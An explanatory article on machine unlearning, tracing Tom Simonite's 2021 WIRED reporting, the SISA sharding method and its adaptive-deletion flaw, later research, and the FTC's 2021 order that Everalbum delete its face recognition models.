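# Tom Simonite's Reporting on Machine Unlearning

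## The 2021 article and the problem it described

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influences it, with less computation than retraining the model from scratch. Computer scientists have worked on the problem under that name since 2015, largely because privacy laws give people a right to have their data erased, and erasing data from a trained model is hard. In August 2021 the technology magazine WIRED published an article on the subject for general readers, *Now That Machines Can Learn, Can They Unlearn?*, by its reporter Tom Simonite.

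Simonite joined WIRED in June 2017 and covered artificial intelligence there as a senior writer, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. He later became an editor at the magazine and then left for The Washington Post. *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*, the site's notice of that move, mentions his inside account for WIRED of how the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google.

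Simonite interviewed Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, about unlearning. The university's engineering school published a short notice about the article, Lerner (2021), *Aaron Roth on ‘Machine Unlearning’*, which quotes Roth as saying the research aims "to find some middle ground". The middle ground is between deleting a person's record but leaving the model unchanged, and rebuilding the model without the record. Rebuilding is expensive, since companies spend millions of dollars training models that recognize faces or rank social posts. Roth asked whether they could remove all influence of the person's data and still "avoid the full cost of retraining from scratch". Removing all influence is a demanding goal, and much of the later debate in the field is about how far a method may fall short of it.

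The education company DeepLearning.AI summarized the article in *Deep Unlearning*, which describes two approaches. Some researchers prepare for deletion before training, for instance by splitting the data among several models, though a second team soon found a flaw in that method. Others try to remove an example's effect after training. A group from Google, Cornell and the University of Waterloo had shown how to do this for models whose loss function, the formula that measures their errors, meets certain mathematical conditions.

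Other readers treated the article mainly as an introduction to a young field. We Count lists it under ethics and trust in its library of learning resources on inclusive AI, in an entry titled *Now That Machines Can Learn, Can They Unlearn?* The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* drew from it the point that organizations have a reason not to honor a request if honoring it means paying for the whole training run again. The report also cited the article for the point that the techniques were at an early stage and did not yet work very well.

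### How training data ends up in a model

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights on the connections between simple computing units. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes how training sets them. The algorithm first gives every weight a random value. It then draws an example from the data and computes the loss, which here measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. Next it computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is w → w − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The algorithm repeats these updates over the whole dataset, usually many times.

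After training, the developer has a list of numbers, and the model no longer needs the examples to run, so erasing a database record does not change the model. For example, suppose the "model" is just the average age of four patients, aged 30, 40, 50 and 80, which is 50. If the hospital erases the oldest patient's record, the stored average is still 50, though the average of the remaining three is 40. In this case, anyone who kept the total can easily correct the average by subtracting 80 from 200 and dividing by three.

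A neural network has no such total to subtract from. Bourtoule and colleagues give four reasons why unlearning is hard in its case.

One difficulty is that researchers have only a limited understanding of how a single data point affects a model's parameters. Techniques called influence functions can trace a particular prediction back to training examples, but they need second-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation, and in 2019 it was not obvious how to extend them to the parameters of a deep network.

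Training is also random. The algorithm draws examples in small batches, perhaps 32 at a time, in an order that changes with each pass through the data, and processors working in parallel add more randomness. Two runs on the same data will generally produce different parameters.

Each update also builds on all the earlier ones. Take a model with a single parameter w that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number it is trained on. If it is trained on 8 and then 4, w moves to 4 and stays there. Suppose the owner of the 8 asks for deletion. Subtracting the step that the 8 caused would put w back at 0, but a model trained only on the 4 would have ended at 2. Subtraction gives the wrong result because the 8 also changed the size of the next step. In a real network, this happens across millions of weights and many steps.

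Lastly, many different models fit the same data about equally well, and training may produce any of them, so it is very hard to connect a given data point with the particular model that results. Zach Izzo, a Stanford mathematician quoted in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to the Data-Deletion Conundrum* (2021), observed that retraining many complicated models can produce a completely different result even when no one's data has been deleted. Even the target of unlearning therefore takes some care to define.

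### What a model can reveal, and what the law grants

This matters mainly because a model's parameters sometimes give away private information. Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) collected early examples. On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, attackers who watched how recommendations changed could infer six purchases per user with 90% accuracy, for over a million users. Attackers with access to a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and some demographic facts about a patient, could infer the patient's genetic markers with up to 75% accuracy. Deletion would presumably help less in the warfarin case, since a model can learn the general link between genes and dose from the remaining patients.

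People with unusual data are the most exposed. A model has few similar examples to generalize from, so it will probably memorize an outlier's record, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, one of Bourtoule's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM in 2022. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a standard measure of memorization. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model trained with it predicts its label correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". If 95% of models trained with the photograph predicted "chair" and 5% of those trained without it did (the figures are invented), the score would be 0.9. Strong memorization leaves a trace that an attacker can look for. In a membership inference attack,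 the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Membership is sensitive in itself if, say, everyone in the set had the same disease. Attackers can sometimes extract the training data itself, as researchers did with the language model GPT-2 in 2020.

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), headed *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, entitles people to have an organization erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds. Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists these grounds in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. They include the organization no longer needing the data for its original purpose, the organization having processed the data unlawfully, and the person withdrawing consent when no other lawful basis remains. California's privacy law lets people find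 out how a business uses their data and ask for its deletion, even, as *Deep Unlearning* notes, after the business has sold it.

When Simonite wrote, it was open to interpretation whether these rights covered models trained on the data. According to *Deep Unlearning*, "some observers" thought the GDPR could force companies to remove data's influence from trained models. In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) cite legal scholars who thought that continuing to use such a model could be illegal under some readings of the law. As an example from ordinary research, the paper describes an email that one of the team had received from the UK Biobank, a collection of genetic and medical records from half a million volunteers. The email said that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should no longer use their data. By then, scientists had trained thousands of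 models on the collection.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The simplest way to comply is full retraining, or training the model again from scratch without the deleted data. Nobody disputes that this works, and researchers judge other methods against it. Because training is random, retraining can produce many different models, so researchers require an unlearning method to match the distribution of those models rather than any single one.

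Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the examples that the model is to unlearn) and A the training algorithm. Then A(D) is a model trained on everything, and A(D − F) is a fully retrained one. An unlearning procedure U takes the existing model, the forget set and the data, and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr( U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R ) = Pr( A(D − F) ∈ R ).

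Under Ginart and colleagues' definition, a data point has been deleted if training and then unlearning gives the same distribution of models as training without that point. Bourtoule and colleagues use essentially the same definition. Models trained on the same data may have different parameters, and identical parameters may result from different data, so examining the finished model cannot show whether a company unlearned the data. The assurance has to come from the procedure, so Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the company is honest and runs it correctly.

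Approximate unlearning asks for less. It adjusts an existing model so that it resembles a retrained one, with a weaker guarantee or none. Thudi, Jia and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, describe the motive as saving computing costs. Where there is a guarantee, it commonly takes the following form, which Triantafillou and colleagues set out:

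Pr( A(D − F) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R ) + δ,

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Izzo and his senior colleague James Zou proposed a use for methods of this kind as a stopgap: remove most of a person's traces quickly, and retrain fully later, when computing is cheaper.

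Under either definition, a model that has successfully unlearned a photo of a cat may still label that photo correctly, because it was trained on many other cat photos, and so would a model retrained without it. Unlearning only has to remove the *additional* effect of training on that photo. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of removing a whole concept or behavior from a few examples. Most of the literature uses one word for both, but a person who asks a company to delete their data is asking for untraining.

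### Why differential privacy is not deletion

Roth is best known for his work on differential privacy, a technique that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies already use, according to NIST, the US standards agency. It might seem to make unlearning unnecessary. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one input to a computation can change the probabilities of its outputs. A training algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single data point, and any set R of possible results,

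Pr( A(D₁) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( A(D₂) ∈ R ).

Developers usually achieve this by adding carefully measured random noise during the computation. If ε is small, an observer can learn very little about whether any one person took part.

For a single deletion request, this is much like the condition for approximate unlearning. If the original model hardly depends on any one person, it is already close to what retraining without that person would give, and Ginart and colleagues consider the idea of training privately and then ignoring deletion requests. But Bourtoule and colleagues point out that the limit on each person's influence stays above zero, whereas deletion in their sense requires zero. A developer also cannot set ε to zero, because removing one person would then leave the distribution of models unchanged, and so would removing each further person until the dataset was empty. The algorithm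 would produce the same models from a full dataset as from no data, so it could not learn anything.

The gap also widens with every request. If each deletion can shift the probabilities by a factor of e^ε, then k deletions can shift them by e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one deletion allows a factor of about 1.1, but a hundred allow a factor of about 22,000. These are worst cases and the actual drift may be much smaller, but a bound that large is too loose to be a useful guarantee. Roth described the same problem in Communications of the ACM, saying that as more people ask for removal, even models with privacy protections "quickly start looking different" from what retraining would have produced.

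An algorithm can also support deletion without protecting privacy. Ginart and colleagues imagine one that outputs its entire dataset. It supports perfect deletion, since one can remove a row and publish the dataset again, but it provides no privacy. Unlearning therefore doesn't guarantee privacy for people whose data remains in the dataset.

### The field before the article

Cao and Yang, at Columbia University, introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015. Their method works like the patients' average above, keeping a small number of sums and subtracting deleted examples from them. With it, removing a sample from one malware detector took less than a second instead of over a day. Four years later, Ginart and colleagues at Stanford defined deletion for algorithms that involve randomness. They also built two versions of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, that handled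 deletions on average more than 100 times as efficiently as the usual one.

Unlearning remained difficult for deep neural networks. Cao and Yang's method needs a learning algorithm whose queries to the data are fixed in advance, but each step in training a neural network depends on the previous one. Bourtoule and colleagues doubted that the k-means approach would work for all kinds of model.

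## Retraining only part of a model, and the flaw found in that method

In 2019 Bourtoule and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed a way to unlearn data from neural networks exactly. Their method, which they called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, limits in advance how much of the system each record can affect. The developer can then remove a record by retraining only that part, without working out how the record changed the model.

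### How SISA works

Before training, the developer splits the data at random into shards, putting each record in exactly one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models never exchange updates, so a record can influence only the model for its own shard. To answer a query, the system gets a prediction from every model and takes a majority vote. When someone asks for deletion, the developer removes the record from its shard and retrains that one model.

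For example, with 100,000 records split evenly into 20 shards, each model learns from 5,000 records. Deleting one record means retraining one model on 4,999 records, whereas full retraining would use 99,999, about 20 times as many.

Slicing saves more work within a shard. The developer divides the shard into slices, trains on the first slice and saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. The next stage trains on the first two slices together and ends with another checkpoint, and so on until the last stage trains on the whole shard. The checkpoints take up extra disk space. Suppose there are four slices and the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, or 10 hours in all. If the deleted record was in the last slice, the developer repeats only the last stage from the third checkpoint, which takes 4 hours. If it was in the first slice, the developer repeats all four stages, which takes 10 hours.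 The average over the four slices is 7.5 hours. With more slices, the average falls towards two-thirds of the full time, so slicing makes retraining after a single random deletion at most 1.5 times faster on average.

The method for combining the votes must not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to decide which shard's model to trust on each query. They dropped the idea because it improved accuracy only modestly and the extra model might also have needed retraining after a deletion.

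### How much it saves

A company may prefer to collect requests and handle them as a batch. If there are S shards and K random requests, a given shard escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

With 20 shards, the company would have to retrain about 13 after 20 requests and 19 after 60, which is nearly everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only with fewer than about three requests per shard.

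They tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each and measured speed by the number of samples used in retraining. On Purchase, a set of 250,000 shopping records, SISA handled 8 requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On SVHN, about 600,000 images of house-number digits, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on both. On ImageNet, 1.28 million photos in 1,000 categories, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points.

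Much of the fall in speed comes from the number of requests. By the formula, 8 requests reach about 7 of the 20 shards, 18 reach about 12, and 39 reach about 17. The loss of accuracy comes from having too little data per shard. Splitting ImageNet 20 ways leaves each model about 64 photos per category, compared with about 3,000 per digit for SVHN.

For harder tasks, the paper recommends transfer learning, which adapts a model already trained on public data to the users' data. The team adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images in 100 categories. With 10 shards, the adapted system was about 4 percentage points less accurate than an unsharded one when scored on its first guess, and less than 1 point less accurate when scored on its top five. The paper's introduction puts the loss at about 2 points. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the 19-point loss on ImageNet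 would shrink to 2, because CIFAR-100 is a different task. SISA also cannot make the system unlearn any of the public data used to train the original model.

The savings depend on how many people ask for their data to be removed. Bourtoule and colleagues cite Google figures on requests to remove search results, which suggest about one request per million data points. People may feel differently about a model trained on their faces. Even at that rate, a billion records would bring about a thousand requests, far more than 20 shards can usefully handle in one batch, so the company would need more shards or smaller batches.

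If the developer knows who is likely to request deletion, it can group their data in a few small shards. In a simulation with users in three countries, this reduced the amount of retraining and lowered accuracy by about one point. The paper warns that this could make predictions less fair, since people for whom models already work badly may be the most likely to request deletion.

### Requests that depend on the model

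All these calculations assume that deletion requests don't depend on what the model has revealed. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed that SISA's guarantee fails without this assumption. Roth, whom Simonite interviewed, co-wrote the paper. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the WIRED article mentions this flaw.

Adaptive deletion requests depend on what the published model has already revealed. For example, security researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people might then ask for their data to be deleted. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, describe a user, Alice, who tries a new language model and sees no reason to object. Weeks later, after the developer has updated the model to honor other people's requests, Alice finds that it outputs her personal information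 and asks the developer to delete her data.

This is a problem for SISA because the developer shuffles the records into shards only once. The model's answers depend on that shuffle, so deletion requests based on those answers do too, and the remaining records are no longer randomly arranged. Full retraining would shuffle them again.

Gupta and colleagues demonstrate this with a very simple model, a lookup table that returns the correct label for any record in its shard and a blank for anything else. The dataset contains every record exactly twice, and the developer splits it at random into three shards. If the two copies of a record land in different shards, two of the three models return the correct label and the vote is correct. If both land in the same shard, two models return a blank and the vote is wrong. The second copy lands in a different shard from the first with probability 2/3,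 so the system gets about two-thirds of the records right.

Now suppose that everyone whose record the system gets right asks for deletion, which removes 200 of 300 pairs. In each of the 100 remaining pairs, both copies are in the same shard. SISA retrains the affected models without the deleted records but leaves the remaining records in their shards, so the system gets every one of them wrong. Full retraining would reshuffle the 100 pairs and again get about 67 right. The chance that a new shuffle would put both copies in the same shard for all 100 pairs is (1/3)^100, or about 2 in 10^48. SISA is therefore certain to produce an outcome that full retraining would practically never produce, which rules out even a loose form of approximate unlearning.

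None of the retrained models was trained on a deleted record. However, the remaining data is still divided according to the original random split, from which the deletion requests have selectively removed records. The people making the requests needed to see only the system's predictions, not the separate models.

Real models are less tidy than lookup tables, so the team also attacked neural networks trained on three standard image datasets: CIFAR-10 (small color photos), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Each shard's model was public. Neural networks tend to be overconfident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident in the image's correct label. The attacker then deleted every image that seemed to belong to the first half of the shards.

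After the deletions, the team recorded a 1 if the models for the targeted half of the shards were less accurate on average than the others, and a 0 if not. Under full retraining, either half is equally likely to be less accurate, so the result should average 0.5 over many trials. Over 300 trials for each dataset, with 2 or 6 shards, the 95% confidence intervals for this average all lay between 0.82 and 1. The attack worked even when the attacker guessed poorly. On MNIST with two shards, the attacker picked the right shard only 54% of the time, but the average was still above 0.92.

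According to Gupta and colleagues, unlearning methods avoid this weakness and keep their guarantees if they use no randomness or generate it only after a deletion request arrives. One of these is the method from Google, Cornell and Waterloo for models with suitable loss functions. But SISA works with almost any kind of model, so Gupta's team tried to repair it.

### Hiding the shuffle

The repair uses differential privacy, which developers normally use to hide people's records, to hide the method's own random choices, such as which records went into which shard. If the published predictions reveal almost nothing about those choices, then deletion requests based on the predictions can't depend on them much either. The old assignment of records to shards is then nearly as good as a new one, and the guarantee for ordinary requests nearly holds for these requests too. The proof also requires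 the developer to draw each shard independently, so in the repaired version a record may be in several shards or in none.

In practice the system adds noise to the vote before it publishes a prediction. Each prediction still gives away a little, so the developer keeps a running total and fully retrains, with a new shuffle, when the total reaches a limit. The number of predictions allowed between full retrainings is

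ε² / (8 ε′² ln(1/δ)),

where ε′ is the privacy cost of one prediction, and ε and δ set the overall limit. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.000001 and ε′ = 0.01, the system can make 22 predictions. The noise in each would be on the order of 100 votes, so there would also have to be hundreds of shards for the majority to show through.

The guarantee is also weak. Under it, except for unlucky sequences of requests, the probability of any outcome is at most e^α times its probability under full retraining, plus β. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, α is about ε²k for k shards and β is about e^(−ε²k/2), so lowering one raises the other. For β to be 0.01, ε²k must be about 9.2, which makes e^α about 10,000, so an outcome could be 10,000 times more likely than under full retraining without breaking the guarantee. Gupta and colleagues admit that "in most realistic settings they will not give useful parameters",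 and hope that later work will improve the constants.

In its experiments, the team added noise during training and increased it until the test no longer detected a difference between SISA and full retraining. This took far less noise than the theorem requires.

| Dataset | Shards | Attack statistic without noise (95% interval) | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with enough noise to pass the test |
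|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 0.95–0.99 | 44.8% | 39.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 0.89–0.95 | 50.7% | 45.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.98–1.00 | 82.6% | 76.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 0.82–0.90 | 84.9% | 81.0% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.93–0.98 | 96.2% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | 6 | 0.85–0.92 | 97.3% | 91.3% |

The noise lowered accuracy by 1 to 6 points. With the noise, all six confidence intervals included 0.5, but their centers were all above it, at about 0.53 to 0.55. This suggests that the noise weakened the attack but didn't quite stop it. The result covers only one attack, and defending against a stronger one might require more noise.

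Gupta and colleagues foresaw that companies might adopt such methods with very weak settings and advertise them as deletion. They recommend that anyone who deploys a deletion guarantee publish its exact parameters.

### Whether imitating full retraining is enough

The repair still treats full retraining as the ideal. In *Forget Unlearning*, a 2023 paper from the National University of Singapore, Chourasia and Shah argue that even perfect retraining can expose a deleted record when requests are adaptive.

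In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a small database, which contains −2, 2 and either −1 or 1. The sum is therefore −1 or 1. Suppose everyone with a negative number leaves if the published sum is negative, and everyone with a positive number leaves otherwise. The database that contained −1 is left with only the 2, and the one that contained 1 is left with only the −2. The new sum is exactly what full retraining would give, yet an observer who knows the pattern and sees only that sum can tell whether the deleted record was −1 or 1.

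Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can satisfy a version of the adaptive definition that allows no error and still leak in this way. In their construction, someone who designs the pattern of requests and later sees only one updated model can identify a record deleted at the tenth step with at least 99% probability. They also show that a method that keeps hidden partial results, as SISA keeps its shards and models, may gradually reveal a deleted record over many releases, even if the requests are not adaptive.

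The attack requires knowing how people's deletion requests depend on the model. An outsider would usually have only a rough idea of this, but that may sometimes be enough. For example, if an attack exposes one member of a small community and the other members then have their data deleted, an outsider could learn something about the exposed person from the community's absence from the next model.

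Chourasia and Shah would require the updated model to be close to one that someone could have produced without the deleted record or any requests it influenced. They would also forbid storing hidden results. They prove that deletion in this sense is impossible unless the method also protects the people whose records remain.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, consider this definition too restrictive. It would forbid publishing an exact total, or running a public bulletin board from which users can remove their posts. They agree that full retraining is an unsafe ideal, but their reason is different. One person's deletion can expose someone else. Suppose a service publishes the median of five ages, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, which is 40. If the 60-year-old leaves, the median of the remaining four (taking the lower of the two middle values) is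 30, which is another user's age. They also construct a task that a system can perform privately as long as nobody leaves. But an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time.

In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) propose relaxing the standard to protect only against an attacker who obtains what the system has stored. They think an attacker who knows all the remaining data is unrealistic. Cianfarani and Cohen note that definitions ignoring adaptive requests remain popular.

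### Sharding since 2021

Work on exact unlearning continues, mostly with smaller models. *IDSISA* (2026) lets the models for different shards learn from one another, and after a deletion retrains every model that the record could have influenced. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, returns to the idea of keeping sums and subtracting from them. Its method was within 2 points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 datasets, and on tasks with few categories its expected delay per deletion was 4 to 483 times shorter. But these figures are for a version that deletes only a record's label and keeps the unlabelled input, so a person's photo would still be in the system.

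SISA in its original form has not proved practical for large language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls its overhead "prohibitive at LLM scale". *DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists the sources of overhead: storing the models and their checkpoints, retraining them, and running all of them for every query. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that SISA also doesn't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

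Some researchers shard the data only for the last stage of training. In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), the developer starts with an existing language model such as Llama and trains small sets of added parameters on separate shards of private data. Deletion then takes much less computation, but the method can delete only the private data, not the text the original model learned from.

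The largest system built on a similar idea is probably FlexOlmo, a language model with 37 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text. They then kept that model fixed and trained an extra module, called an expert, for each of seven other datasets, such as news, code or Reddit posts. A component called a router decides which experts process each piece of text. The operator can remove a dataset without retraining by removing its expert. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks.

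Separating the data reduces accuracy less than SISA's results on ImageNet might suggest. A version with four datasets averaged 47.8 on a set of standard tests. A comparable model trained without separating the data averaged 51.5 with about twice the computing, and 46.3 with the same computing and half the data.

FlexOlmo, though, deletes whole datasets, not individual records. To remove one person's posts exactly, the operator would have to drop the entire Reddit expert or retrain it, and its original training used 50 billion tokens (word fragments). No public text can be removed this way because every expert builds on it. The best scores also depend on an optional step that tunes the router on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones. Removing an expert after that step may leave a faint trace of its data in the router. Bourtoule and colleagues avoided this problem by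 using a simple vote.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends this approach to the later stages of training, where keeping the shared layers fixed did not work. Each expert instead gets its own copy of those layers, and the developer averages the copies afterwards, so removing a dataset would also mean recomputing the average. *EMO* (2026) argues that assigning data to experts by predefined subject is too restrictive and limits the whole model's performance. It instead lets the experts specialize during joint training, which gives up the isolation that exact deletion depends on. In October 2026 Cianfarani and Cohen still described unlearning methods in general as "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments".

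## The order to delete Everalbum's models, and later deletion law

In May 2021, three months before Simonite's article appeared, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a San Francisco company, to delete every face recognition model it had built with its users' photos. The FTC enforces consumer protection law, including a ban on deceptive business practices. Its order dealt with the misused training data without requiring unlearning.

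### The Ever app and Paravision

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum began offering a photo storage app called Ever in 2015, and about 12 million people installed it. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped photos by the faces in them. Everalbum switched face recognition on for everyone who used the mobile app and gave them no way to turn it off.

In May 2018 the app began asking users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union whether they wanted face recognition, and kept it off unless they agreed. Users elsewhere did not get this choice until April 2019. But from July 2018 the company told all users on an online help page that by turning face recognition on, they were "letting us know that it's ok" to use the face data in their photos. This was misleading for most users, because the feature was already on. About 300,000 people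 answered the app's question, and about a quarter of them chose to turn face recognition off.

When customers asked how to delete an account, Everalbum's staff repeatedly told them that deactivating it would permanently delete their photos and videos. About 36,000 users had deactivated their accounts since January 2017, but the company did not delete any of their photos until at least October 2019.

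Meanwhile, the company was using Ever photos to develop its own face recognition technology. It extracted millions of faces from the photos and combined them with public datasets to make four training sets.

| Training set | Ever users left out | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None by location | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | Residents of the US and the EU | Discarded after testing |
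| June 2018 | Residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Submitted to NIST for accuracy tests |
| August 2019 | Everyone who had not switched face recognition on | Used in Ever and sold to businesses |

Everalbum sold the last version under the name Paravision, for uses such as security and payments. This commercial product used photos only from people who had opted in to face recognition, and Everalbum did not give customers any of the photos. However, the app had asked users only whether it should make albums of them and their friends, not whether it could use their photos to help build a product for other companies. The friends in the photos may not have agreed to anything.

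All four sets also excluded photos from accounts that were already deactivated. Everalbum therefore did not train on most of the photos it had wrongly kept, though some people may have deactivated their accounts after their photos had gone into a training set.

### What the company had to delete

The FTC announced a proposed settlement in January 2021, after a 5–0 vote, and the FTC later made it final by 4–0. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company three deletion duties:

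- within 30 days, the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- within 90 days, all face embeddings (strings of numbers that describe a face) from users who had not expressly consented to their creation;
- within 90 days, "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with images or other biometric data from Ever users.

The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material only to meet another legal duty, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit.

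The duty to delete models was broader than the duty to delete face embeddings. It had no exception for users who had consented, so Everalbum had to delete even the model from August 2019. The duty was also broader than the charges, which were that Everalbum had misled users about the face recognition setting and about deletion. Neither charge was that training on the photos was illegal in itself.

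The FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its models so that the company would "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to Chopra (2021), *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. Chopra, then one of the five commissioners, called this "an important course correction". In 2019 the FTC had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms they had improved with illegally obtained data on children, and had let Facebook keep its face recognition technology. Google and YouTube paid a fine of $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, according to JOLT Digest's *Everalbum, Inc*, a case note from Harvard Law School. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the FTC, called the Everalbum order a "significant precedent" for machine learning.

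Everalbum paid no fine, which Chopra regretted. The FTC cannot seek penalties for a first offense of this kind unless it has turned its past decisions into a formal rule, which it had not done. It could fine Everalbum only if the company later broke the order, with a maximum of $43,280 per violation.

The order probably hurt the company less than it might seem, because the company lost its old models but stayed in business. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in 2020. A spokesperson told The Register, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the company had released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used no Ever users' data. That was eight months before the order became final. The company, later renamed Paravision, told the FTC in a 2022 compliance report that it had made the required deletions on time. It also said that it trained the technology it sold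 only on public datasets, images of employees who had consented, and images bought from suppliers that had to obtain consent.

### Why this needed no unlearning

Everalbum had to destroy its models, so it did not have to work out how the photos had changed them. It could then train new ones on other data, which amounts to full retraining. This gives the same assurance as exact unlearning if the company deletes every copy of the old models and doesn't use them to build the new ones.

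Unlearning would have saved little computing here anyway. If a developer using SISA had randomly split a million Ever images across 20 shards, each shard would have held about 50,000 of them, and all 20 models would have needed retraining.

An unlearned model would probably not have satisfied the order either. The order covers any model that the company *developed* with Ever data, and a model that has since unlearned the data was still developed with it. This makes the order easier to apply, since the FTC only has to establish what went into the training set, not measure how much the photos still influence the model. But a company that removed that influence would still have to delete the model.

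The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, proposed a different test in February 2020. Under its draft guidance, *AI auditing framework*, a company that receives a person's request to erase their training data must also erase a model based on that data only if the model contains the data or can be used to infer it.

Some models contain personal data by design. A support vector machine, for instance, stores a few of its training examples and uses them to separate categories. If a person whose data is in one of those examples asks for erasure, the company may have to retrain the model without that example or delete the model. The ICO thought retraining should not be "prohibitively costly" for a well-organized company. That is plausible for a support vector machine but much less so for a large neural network.

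Other models leak personal data by accident. The ICO conceded that in these cases erasure might be "difficult or impossible". Unless the person can show that the model reveals their data, the company may be unable to tell whether the request has any basis. Few people could produce such evidence, because they would have to attack the model themselves. The guidance does tell companies to check regularly for leaks. In one of its examples, researchers had reconstructed faces from a face recognition model by sending it random images and watching its confidence scores. Human reviewers could match the reconstructed faces to people in the training data with 95% accuracy.

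Under the ICO's test, Everalbum could have kept any model that did not contain or reveal its users' data. The ICO still rejects the argument that models never store personal data. Its *Debunking data protection myths about AI* repeats that some models can contain their training data.

### Erasure in practice in the European Union

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, a review of how organizations handle erasure requests. Thirty-two authorities collected answers from 764 organizations, and almost two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The review lists seven recurring problems, none of which concerns trained AI models.

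Several of these problems show that organizations struggle to delete even ordinary records. Some treated closing a user's account as erasure but kept the data in their internal systems, much as Everalbum did. Half of the authorities raised concerns about data left in backups.

Another recurring problem was that organizations anonymized data instead of deleting it, and sometimes masked only part of it. The board is preparing guidelines on anonymization, which may matter for models too because data protection law does not apply to anonymous information. If nobody could recover personal data from a model, its developer could argue that the model was anonymous and that erasure requests did not apply to it.

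The review also gives some idea of how often people ask for erasure, which largely determines how much retraining a method like SISA can save. Most of the organizations that replied had received no requests in the previous two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. However, only about a tenth of the 7,943 organizations contacted replied, and more than half of those were public bodies. Customers were more willing to make requests than people dealing with public services, so a popular AI product could receive far more.

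### Model deletion orders since 2019

Lawyers call a model deletion order "algorithmic disgorgement". As the law firm Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes, the FTC used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. That order covered any "algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from the data. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, thought that the Everalbum settlement was probably the first to require a company to delete technology developed with improperly obtained data as well as the data itself, but the Cambridge Analytica order came earlier. The Everalbum case was the FTC's first to focus mainly on the misuse of face recognition.

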